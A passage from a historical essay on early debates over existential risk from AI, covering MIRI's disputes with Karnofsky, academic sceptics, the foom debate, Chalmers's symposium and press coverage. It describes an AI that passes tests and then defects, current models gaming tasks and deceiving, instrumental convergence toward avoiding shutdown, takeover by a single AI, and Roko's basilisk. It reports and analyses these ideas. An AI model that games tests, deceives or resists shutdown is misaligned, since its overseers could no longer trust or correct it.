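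Muehlhauser also argued for starting early because companies had strong incentives to build AI but weak ones to consider its risks to society. The change might also be sudden, he argued, even if no AI improved itself. If computers became powerful enough long before anyone knew how to write the program, whoever finally wrote it could run billions of copies almost at once.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky explained why he did not want to rely on tests. He described an AI whose real goal is to make people smile. While it can only do so by making them happy, it will pass 10,000 trials. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it will do that instead, and the trials will have given no warning. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude goal would break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully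 understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood.

On this point Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. Today's models sometimes find ways to score well on a task without doing what their designers wanted, even when they can correctly describe what that was. But people have caught many such cases early and with little harm, which he did not expect.

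Karnofsky was right that useful AI tools would come first, and safety researchers now use them every day. But AI companies use the same tools to build the next generation of AI, so safety research has gained less time from them than he hoped. Yudkowsky had warned of roughly this in 2013, saying that by the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them, according to the meeting summary that MIRI (2014) published. Tallinn's case for starting early therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2011. However, it was only a case for somebody to start, and it gave donors little help in judging whether the Institute had started on the right things.

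### A small group outside the universities

Muehlhauser admitted that the Oxford institute published much more and had a university's credibility. He thought the Singularity Institute could do things that a university could not, such as pursue research that most academics would find weird, run a reference site on AI risk written by dozens of part-time researchers, or recruit young mathematicians through fiction. Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute, also saw advantages in having one group inside academia and one outside. The outside group could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. If one of the two were about to shut down, he said, it would probably be the one to support.

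Yudkowsky had a much lower opinion of universities. He told the October 2013 meeting that many separate things were wrong with academia and that together they had led to almost no attempts at Friendly AI research, let alone successes. He had also noticed that newcomers rarely asked what could go wrong with their own ideas. He thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand the problem to anyone else.

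The three outsiders disagreed with nearly all of this. Karnofsky thought academics lacked only the habit of choosing problems by their importance, and would do good work if somebody got them to work on this one. He and Amodei expected it to be fairly easy to rally people behind safety. Steinhardt and Amodei said a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into mathematics.

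Three months later, in *01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed how to interest other researchers. Steinhardt suggested that part of the problem was how MIRI communicated. He would have begun with the harm that badly engineered software already does and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper like that, but said some people were not excited by the approach.

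Steinhardt's approach worked. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a widely read paper he published in 2016 with Amodei and several colleagues, treated AI safety as a matter of preventing accidents in machine learning, and many academics who had ignored Friendly AI took an interest. Yudkowsky had underestimated these academics. Still, hardly any of them had worked on the problem before 2014, and an independent charity had been able to start work without their approval.

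This stemmed from a disagreement about how well the world copes with strange new dangers. In January 2014 Yudkowsky brought up Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb and got Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Yudkowsky suspected that a modern president would never read such a letter. Karnofsky thought that a richer world had more people with the money and freedom to study odd problems, and gave MIRI as an example. He was also wary of grand plans. He said that people who tried to foresee the far future had a very bad record, while people who simply did good things had a very good one.

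### Drawing in people and donors

The Institute had made this defense before the 2012 post, telling Karnofsky in February 2011 that its "evangelism" was groundwork for a future research team. Muehlhauser's examples were the Sequences, the Singularity Summit, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction about a Harry who tries to think like a scientist. The Summit had brought in a donor who joined the board and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote two papers on the subject. Muehlhauser also pointed out that the leading AI textbook now had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI.

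Some readers wanted better evidence. One saw no sign that anybody likely to build a dangerous AI had been persuaded not to. Another commenter replied by mentioning Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn and Yudkowsky had both described as the head of Google's research on general AI. A later comment admitted that Google did not really have a team working on general AI.

Karnofsky wrote that he had enjoyed all three of Muehlhauser's examples but did not find them sufficient. His best answer to Muehlhauser was that the Institute's replies had made its mission broader. Muehlhauser had defended the Institute against several technical objections by describing its aims more loosely. Donors can check whether a charity develops a particular theory as promised, but if it says it will do whatever reduces the danger from AI, they have much less to check and need to be very confident in the people who run it.

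Later events were better evidence for the Institute's recruiting than the examples it gave. At a workshop it held in November 2012, Paul Christiano and others worked on a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Christiano later helped lead OpenAI's work on learning goals from human judgments. Muehlhauser also kept to the plan he had described. He told the 2013 meeting that MIRI had turned to technical research partly because other groups had taken over its earlier work. The Institute had helped launch one of them, the Center for Applied Rationality, which trained people in reasoning. He had also found that mathematics attracted people with more ability than strategy did, and interested more academics.

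### The failures of a young charity

Soon after Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that he had lacked the ability to run the Institute and had known it. He had hoped that other people would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded either. He said the Institute had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had kept giving. If that is right, donors might have prevented the improvements Karnofsky welcomed if they had followed his advice a few years earlier. But Muehlhauser replied that several of those improvements had cost very little.

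Another commenter, who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and other charities take years to grow from volunteer groups into professional organizations, thought the Institute's troubles were normal. Muehlhauser was more critical. When he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had found many of the solutions to its problems in the handbook *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*.

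One reader worried that if the staff had ignored the basic books on running a charity, they might also be ignoring the basics of AI when they disagreed with the experts. Another critic argued that planning is to some extent the same skill in any field, so the Institute's poor record gave reason to doubt its ability to choose research. Yudkowsky answered that choosing good mathematical problems was a different skill from running a nonprofit, and that he had "not ever, ever claimed to be good at managing people". He was right that many good researchers are poor managers, but he was asking donors to trust his choice of problems, and in 2012 he had few research results to show them.

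The staff defended their handling of the theft with more success. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. The Institute's board expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from charity to charity until somebody prosecutes them. But a reader noticed that no outside accountant audited the Institute's books. Muehlhauser said that California required an audit only of charities that raised at least $2 million a year, which was a weak excuse after such a large theft, and that he was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for an audit.

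Muehlhauser had already told Karnofsky that most of Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing. In his reply, for example, he quoted a writer who had tried to summarize one of Yudkowsky's debates and given up because the points were so unclear, and added, "I know the feeling!" He also wrote that the Institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organization. He had told his colleagues that one reason to help launch the Center for Applied Rationality was that they needed to become more rational themselves.

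He disagreed that donors should withhold their money. He at first doubted that donor-advised funds would respect their clients' wishes, but after looking into it he agreed with Karnofsky that they almost certainly would. His main argument was that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had supporters and donors and had learned how to run a charity whose purpose sounded like science fiction. He conceded that a new organization would start without the Institute's bad reputation. If someone founded a more effective and equally flexible one, he wrote, the Institute should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people. Two readers gave a total of $4,100 in response to his post, while a third wrote that Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI had lowered his opinion of the Institute.

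## The academic case that the danger was remote or the work unscientific

Karnofsky and the Institute's staff at least agreed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but many AI researchers did not. Some said that human-level AI was so far off that nobody could usefully prepare for it. Others found mistakes in the argument that it would be dangerous whenever it came. Still others objected to the warnings because they thought these frightened the public and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

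### Too far off to matter

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, took up the subject early. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, it had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, who each criticized later warnings. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA.

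*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over AI. The panel treated both ideas mainly as popular fears spread by novels and films. It wanted researchers to explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" to the public and to turn attention to more immediate problems. Progress in AI, unlike the sudden advances that biologists faced in 1975, had been so gradual that its own researchers found it somewhat disappointing.

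Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the radical outcomes were unlikely, a serious gap in a report that asked scientists to reassure people. They wrote that the panel generally agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and that some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. The Singularity Institute could have endorsed both requests. The panel did choose its nearer problems well. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to study their victims and attack them in secret, though the chairs knew of no such case at the time. Attackers now regularly use AI to break into computer networks.

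About five years later, in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers now felt differently, mainly because computer vision had finally begun to work.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was much less impressed by the same advance. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. A program could now pick out pictures of cats, he wrote, but it did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no wants and could not explain how it knew things. Brooks did not expect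 faster computers to close this gap. He compared the problem to flight, where engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century but had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does, helped by working out the mathematics of a stall.

Brooks also cited a study for MIRI in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and people in every decade had tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. This was his best point, but it applied equally to his own forecast that human-level AI would take centuries.

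*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) called for more research on the risk and answered the complaint that its two writers thought AI was near. Both writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to begin work because they thought a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination, as it does with climate change. They added that the fear was of people dying as a side effect of whatever a machine was trying to do, and that nobody serious feared a machine that would wake up and decide to kill people. Brooks had missed this, and spent much of his essay explaining how hard it would be to build a machine that was evil on purpose.

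Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems he worked on to the danger that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. He compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference a year later.

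Ng's joke rested on a reasonable argument. People planning for a crowded Mars before anyone had landed there would not know what the settlements would be like, so most of their plans would be useless. Karnofsky had said much the same when he compared the Institute's work with designing Facebook before the internet. One participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of March 2015 ("UFAI" is unfriendly AI), replied that Ng had chosen as his analogy a problem that would be absurd to work on yet, because several other things have to happen first. Ng had thus assumed what he needed to show. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, and the settlers would have generations to react, but nobody knew whether people would have that much time with AI.

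Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took a more moderate position. According to the same discussion, he agreed with Musk that serious issues would arise once human-level AI was near. He thought this was not near, so people should talk about the risk but not act on it. He and the Institute therefore disagreed mostly about how long the preparations would take, and neither had much evidence about that.

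### Etzioni's survey

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dispute much more public. He supported the book partly with surveys in which AI researchers guessed when human-level AI would arrive and whether it would be good for humanity. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought these surveys misleading and commissioned his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had recognized for long records of important work. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows (41%) who replied.

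| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| After more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| After 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | 0% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

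Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had never asked the fellows about a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself, answered "more than 25 years," and was alarmed to find himself listed among the unworried. Bostrom also expected AI to take longer than the typical expert in his own surveys did. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could have used the same figures to announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They compared his reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it was decades away. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, less than a day before Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

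Unlike Etzioni, Bostrom had asked about harm when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. This was better evidence than Etzioni's, but only 29 of the 100 had replied, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it.

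In a brief response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that he and his critics agreed on the need for data, and left their other disagreements to be settled over time. Dafoe and Russell had won the argument about what the survey meant, but they had not shown that most of the fellows were worried, and no one could have learned from Etzioni's question whether they were.

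### Objections to the argument itself

Ben Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI and did not think it was remote. In October 2010 he estimated that he could build an artificial toddler in about five years with $25 million. He had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisers. When the institute's supporters started telling him that his project could kill everyone, he explained why he disagreed in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

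The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built an advanced general AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
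- An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
- Unless its makers have proved it Friendly, such an AI will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He accepted that anyone who believed all four claims should be afraid. He found the one about random minds plausible but doubted the others. He thought human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed fairly robust. He considered very rapid self-improvement possible but expected a gradual path to it. He also thought the Institute had moved from calling a disaster possible to calling it likely without giving any reason.

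Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any very intelligent system that ran on an affordable computer would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building simple general AIs, such as game characters and robot servants, studying how they behaved, and deciding what to do next once people understood them better.

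One of the Institute's supporters replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values, and that the main worry was that programmers would fail to put human values into the machine in the first place, perhaps because they underestimated how complicated those values were. Muehlhauser took up the disagreement in a public exchange with Goertzel that began in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) started with what the two men agreed on, including the belief that humanity was on a risky course.

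Goertzel's five-year estimate was far too optimistic, but companies have largely followed his method of learning about AI by building and watching it. They have not followed the last part of his plan, in which humanity would stop and choose the next step together. His complaint that nobody had written the argument out properly was fair in 2010. The Institute's short paper from about that year covered the argument's main steps but gave little support for its probabilities.

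### Whether one AI could overtake the world

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. They argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the exchange in a book, and Hanson returned to the question after reading Bostrom.

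Hanson described intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate skills, and he argued that no single discovery improves them all. To surpass the rest of humanity, a project would need better versions of thousands of software parts, and it would be competing with a world of people who were also improving such parts and selling them to one another. If better software helped in writing still better software, it would help the project's rivals too. In 2014 Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and pictured a blacksmith forging one, then waving it in the town square while everyone bowed. Industry required thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of machine intelligence.

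Yudkowsky thought that improvements in intelligence could compound in a way that ordinary inventions do not. He argued that a few changes to ape brains had produced a species that dominated all the others, and that an AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would be changing what produced its next improvement. Hanson answered that this described what might happen, with little evidence that it would.

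So far the evidence mostly supports Hanson. Several companies in two countries have built models of similar ability within months of one another, and new methods have spread quickly between them. But Hanson, like Karnofsky, did not expect one general design to give a model most of its skills at once. He had never seen the choice of design make a huge difference, and he thought software would take centuries to rival people.

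Hanson also argued that without a sudden takeover by one AI, society had little reason to work on AI risk in advance, because law and competition would control AIs as they control companies. The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered an early version of this argument in 2012. Contracts protect people from one another because both sides have something to offer and both respect the courts. Chalmers wrote that a machine far more powerful than people might want nothing they could offer, and might have no reason to obey their laws unless its makers had given it suitable values. Hanson's case against a sudden jump was therefore much stronger than his case against working on the risk in advance.

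### The philosophers' symposium

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers put the argument for an intelligence explosion into a form that other philosophers could attack. He argued that people would build human-level AI within centuries, that this would lead to AI above the human level within decades, and that further rounds of improvement would produce machines as far above the smartest people as people are above mice. He allowed that a catastrophe, or a decision not to build such machines, could prevent this.

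The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that fully endorsed the idea, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly skeptical and about seven that rejected it. Only three of those seven dealt with his premises in detail. The journal had invited many of the contributors, so the count is a poor guide to academic opinion, but the responses show that by 2012 serious people were willing to discuss the subject in print.

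The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the most important objection, which was that progress can stop short of anything extraordinary if each generation of AI brings a smaller improvement than the last. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Chalmers replied that he had defined his series so that each step was at least a fixed size. This answered McDermott's formal point but left open whether machines could keep taking such steps.

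Chalmers agreed that this was the real question. His argument depended on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings at least an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He was disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on this thesis. A teacher in one of his audiences had come closer, asking why there had been no "teaching explosion" if good teachers could train better ones, who trained better ones still. Chalmers thought the explanation might be the limits of the human brain, which machines might not share.

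### Davis on *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book reached a far larger audience than Chalmers's paper had. Bill Gates and Musk recommended it. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Futures* under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously*, calling it a seminal contribution and complaining that people often misrepresented Bostrom's ideas. Karnofsky took the book's reception as a sign that AI experts had no strong unpublished reason for their lack of concern.

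Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was one of the more careful critics. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, praised Bostrom's survey of the ways people might create a superhuman intelligence. But he thought Bostrom had treated intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit, and had assumed that a great deal of it would bring almost unlimited power. He argued that elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule them, and that a faster computer can do nothing a slower one cannot do given enough time.

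Davis also rejected the claim that giving a machine good values would be especially hard. He argued that an AI clever enough to manipulate anyone, as Bostrom imagined, would have to understand what people consider right and wrong, and he could not see why it would then be hard to make it behave accordingly. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, letting the AI read their biographies, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He added that the builders could also put an off switch inside the machine, out of its reach, possibly attached to a small grenade.

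Davis had sent his review to Muehlhauser for comments, and in February 2015 MIRI answered it point by point in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI said that Bostrom had used a single measure of intelligence only to simplify. It thought Davis had badly underrated speed. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI admitted that such a machine would still have to wait for anything physical, such as building a particle accelerator.

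MIRI replied that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Checking whether a program has good values is also harder than checking whether it can recognize a face, because people disagree about ethics and a program with bad values may still work well.

Davis was right that understanding ordinary morality would be one of the easier problems for AI. Current models understand it very well, and they learned it from text long before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. AI companies now give their models principles written in plain language, which is similar to what he proposed. But MIRI was right that understanding morality is not enough, since the same models still sometimes cheat and deceive.

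One of Bostrom's examples was an AI that takes over the galaxy's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Davis answered that nobody should write a program that thinks it may use all the world's resources for such a thing. AI systems have since solved very hard mathematical problems without any such disaster, which supports Davis's view that builders can give an AI a hard but limited goal, at least when the AI is no more powerful than today's systems.

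### Harm to AI research and neglect of present problems

Some critics' objections to the warnings did not depend on ruling the danger out. LeCun thought there was some risk but that the public already overestimated it. Goertzel feared that people who believed the Scary Idea would stop developing a technology that could cure diseases, and Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions left out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell replied that studying how a nuclear power station might melt down does not mean forgetting about cheap electricity.

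The fear that alarm would hold AI back has turned out to be wrong. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2014, and several of the people most worried about the danger went on to found AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If the warnings affected the pace of AI development before 2018, they may well have sped it up.

Other critics thought the subject took attention from more important ones. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. This was a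 strong reply in 2012, when the Singularity Institute spent $1.3 million, too little to pay for a hundred researchers.

Ng went further, saying that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). On this view, people in the industry preferred a frightening story about the distant future to questions about what their products were doing to workers. Critics later extended the complaint to discrimination, privacy and labor rights. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described their concern that speculation about extinction distracts from research and regulation in these areas.

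Ng was right to take job losses seriously, and they have since become a major political issue. But concern about extinction spread during the same years, which is hard to explain if one topic simply pushes out the other. Politicians and journalists do have limited time, and nobody can say how much more of it they would have given to present harms if Bostrom had not written his book. The charge of distraction therefore remains unproven, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

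### What researchers came to think

By the mid-2010s, outsiders were no longer the only people worried about AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed prominent professors and industry scientists who had spoken publicly about extreme risks or a near-term singularity. Larger surveys can show how common such views are, which a list of names cannot.

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Many thought the problem of an AI with badly chosen goals was real, but 63% said that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. These answers were close to LeCun's position, and they suggest that Etzioni had been roughly right about his colleagues' priorities, though his own survey could not show it.

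The same researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, with 2,778 participants from a wider range of conferences and journals, the date was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. A forecast that changes by 13 years in one year is imprecise, and Brooks's point that experts are guessing still applies, but each new date has been earlier and further from his own guess.

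Scientific American reported that half of those who answered a survey in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel and later become president of AAAI, objected that asking about extinction in a survey encourages people to take the idea seriously. Dafoe and Russell had criticized Etzioni for not asking about it at all. The wording probably affects the numbers, but it is unlikely to explain why many of the field's leading figures signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

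*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea was a central step in the Institute's argument around 2010, so many experts held opinions about the danger without knowing the main reason people had given for it. Experts also remained far apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put at 99% and LeCun put at effectively zero.

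### What AI can do now

In 2016 Etzioni had a second reason to think superintelligence was remote. Inverse reported that his institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and no team scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. Three years later the institute's own program scored over 90% on such questions. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

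These results refute most of what Brooks said about machine understanding. Current models know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and they can explain the implications of what they know and reason about what would follow if it were false. They also carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is much more than he expected by the 2040s. Ng's claim that no realistic path led from the systems of 2015 to dangerous ones has held up no better, since today's models descend directly from the neural networks he was working on.

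Brooks was more accurate about robots. He thought they would take a very long time to get hands as skillful as a person's and a direct understanding of the physical world, and they are still far behind programs that work with text and code. According to Robohub, the AI100 report, a long-running study of the field, listed AI with a physical body among the great open challenges in November 2026. But a system that can write programs and persuade people may not need hands to do serious damage.

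None of the fellows who answered Etzioni expected superintelligence within ten years, and ten years later no AI is much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Those who chose "more than 25 years" may still be right. But their answers were never a good reason to wait, because AI has become powerful enough to need careful control even though it still doesn't meet Bostrom's definition.

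It is also unsettled whether there will be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argued against the idea in a journal article more than a decade after Chalmers's paper. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so the process Chalmers described has at least begun. It is still unknown whether each improvement will lead to another as large, as his proportionality thesis requires.

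## What journalists said about the groups, and how the groups responded

Journalists mostly wrote about the people who thought AI was dangerous, while academics argued about whether it was. From 2012 to 2015, the journalists visited the groups' offices, conferences and weekend courses. They suspected the groups of behaving like a cult, relying on rich men with odd politics, picking causes that suited themselves, and mistaking science fiction for research.

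### Films and faith

In 2012 the *New York Observer* ran a cover story about the city's rationalists, people who had met through LessWrong and were trying to think more clearly. Its headline, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set", alluded to religion and to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave humanity. A LessWrong member who started a discussion of the article complained that its description did not match the groups in Toronto and Waterloo, but this was a weak rebuttal because the article was about New York.

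The groups used science fiction too. Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* describes that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where Julia Galef, president of the Center for Applied Rationality, spoke to hundreds of engineers, financial analysts and defense contractors. The screen behind her showed a giant picture from *Blade Runner* of a naked, bloodstained android holding a dove.

### Roko's basilisk

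In July 2014 *Slate* published an article by David Auerbach headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It was about a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko had posted in July 2010. Roko suggested that a future AI, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Anyone who read the argument would then be open to the threat, so people called it Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a look.

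Roko meant this as an objection to the kind of Friendly AI that Yudkowsky wanted to build. Other users promptly rejected it. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, the main reason was that once the AI existed, torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources and do nothing for its plans.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had been shocked that Roko would publish an idea Roko thought would get its readers tortured, and that he had not meant that Roko was right. But at the time he called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought", according to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, so outsiders had some reason to believe he took it seriously.

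Deleting the post did more harm than the post itself, because it made people curious about an argument they would probably have forgotten and stopped LessWrong's members from explaining on their own site what they thought of it. Other websites explained it for them, often wrongly. Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk without establishing how many of them believed in it. Some sites reported that people used the argument to scare readers into giving money to the Institute, but gave no examples. Roko had instead concluded that nobody should build such an AI. When another user told him that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, he answered that he was on the mob's side.

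LessWrong eventually lifted the ban and published its own account, and Yudkowsky admitted he had acted "very foolishly". By then the story had spread well beyond the forum. Auerbach had compared the imagined AI to God, and a scholarly article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treated such thought experiments as a kind of implicit religion.

### A weekend in Berkeley

Sam Frank, a democratic socialist who had been arrested during the Occupy Wall Street protests, was most interested in the groups' politics. His report, *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, appeared in the January 2015 issue of *Harper's*, about a year and a half after he visited MIRI. The title comes from a line in *The Terminator*, and the subtitle refers to the people he met as "apocalyptic libertarians".

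Frank found young men sprawled on beanbags among whiteboards covered in equations. He was wearing a T-shirt that summarized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt was a fair guide to Frank's abilities, then talked about probability and game theory for eight minutes. As they were leaving the room, Yudkowsky suggested that Frank turn his recorder back on, and said that he and his colleagues were starting a "New Enlightenment".

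The next day Frank joined a long weekend workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality. Men outnumbered women about three to one, and classes took up six hours a day. One teacher ran Leverage Research, a Thiel-funded nonprofit with a plan of nearly 300 steps for reaching "an optimal world". He left early one evening to supervise colleagues who were trying to live on three hours of sleep a night and three short naps. One of the center's founders wept during his closing speech while giving thanks for the work of psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman. Frank's roommate, a scientist at Google, called the participants "the nicest people you'd ever meet" but wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

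Frank thought the workshop was insular and far too concerned with productivity. He also noticed a real interest in testable ideas, and the happiness of participants who had met others like themselves after years of isolation. He described something closer to an intense self-help course than to a cult.

His evidence of elitism came mainly from Vassar, who told him that only about one person in three thousand still had certain skills, including argument and reason. Vassar expected these people to lead a nearly total change in culture between 2020 and 2035. But Vassar had resigned as the Institute's president in early 2012 to start a medical research company with $500,000 from Thiel, so his opinions are a poor guide to MIRI's in 2015.

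Harper's also printed results from a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers that complicate the subtitle's description. Of the 1,636 respondents, 88.8% were men, and the average age was 27. Only 40 called themselves reactionaries, a label that covered several kinds of antidemocratic politics. Asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill at least 90% of humanity by 2100, they put an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse ahead of unfriendly AI.

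The best support for the comparison with a cult came much later, from Anna Salamon, who was the center's executive director when Frank visited. She was discussing the Zizians, a small group that had broken away from the Bay Area rationalists and that the authorities have linked to several killings. She said the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics", according to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*. That belief was common well beyond the Zizians, including among many people who never harmed anyone, and Salamon had spent years among people who held it.

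### The conference at Google

Dylan Matthews admired effective altruism, which he had written about for the *Washington Post*, and thought of it mainly as a movement for buying malaria nets and improving the lives of farm animals. In the summer of 2015 he went to its main conference, EA Global, on Google's campus in California. He recalled in an essay eleven years later, *The AI people have been right a lot*, that he was surprised most people there wanted to talk about AI. The main panel consisted of Bostrom, Musk, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI.

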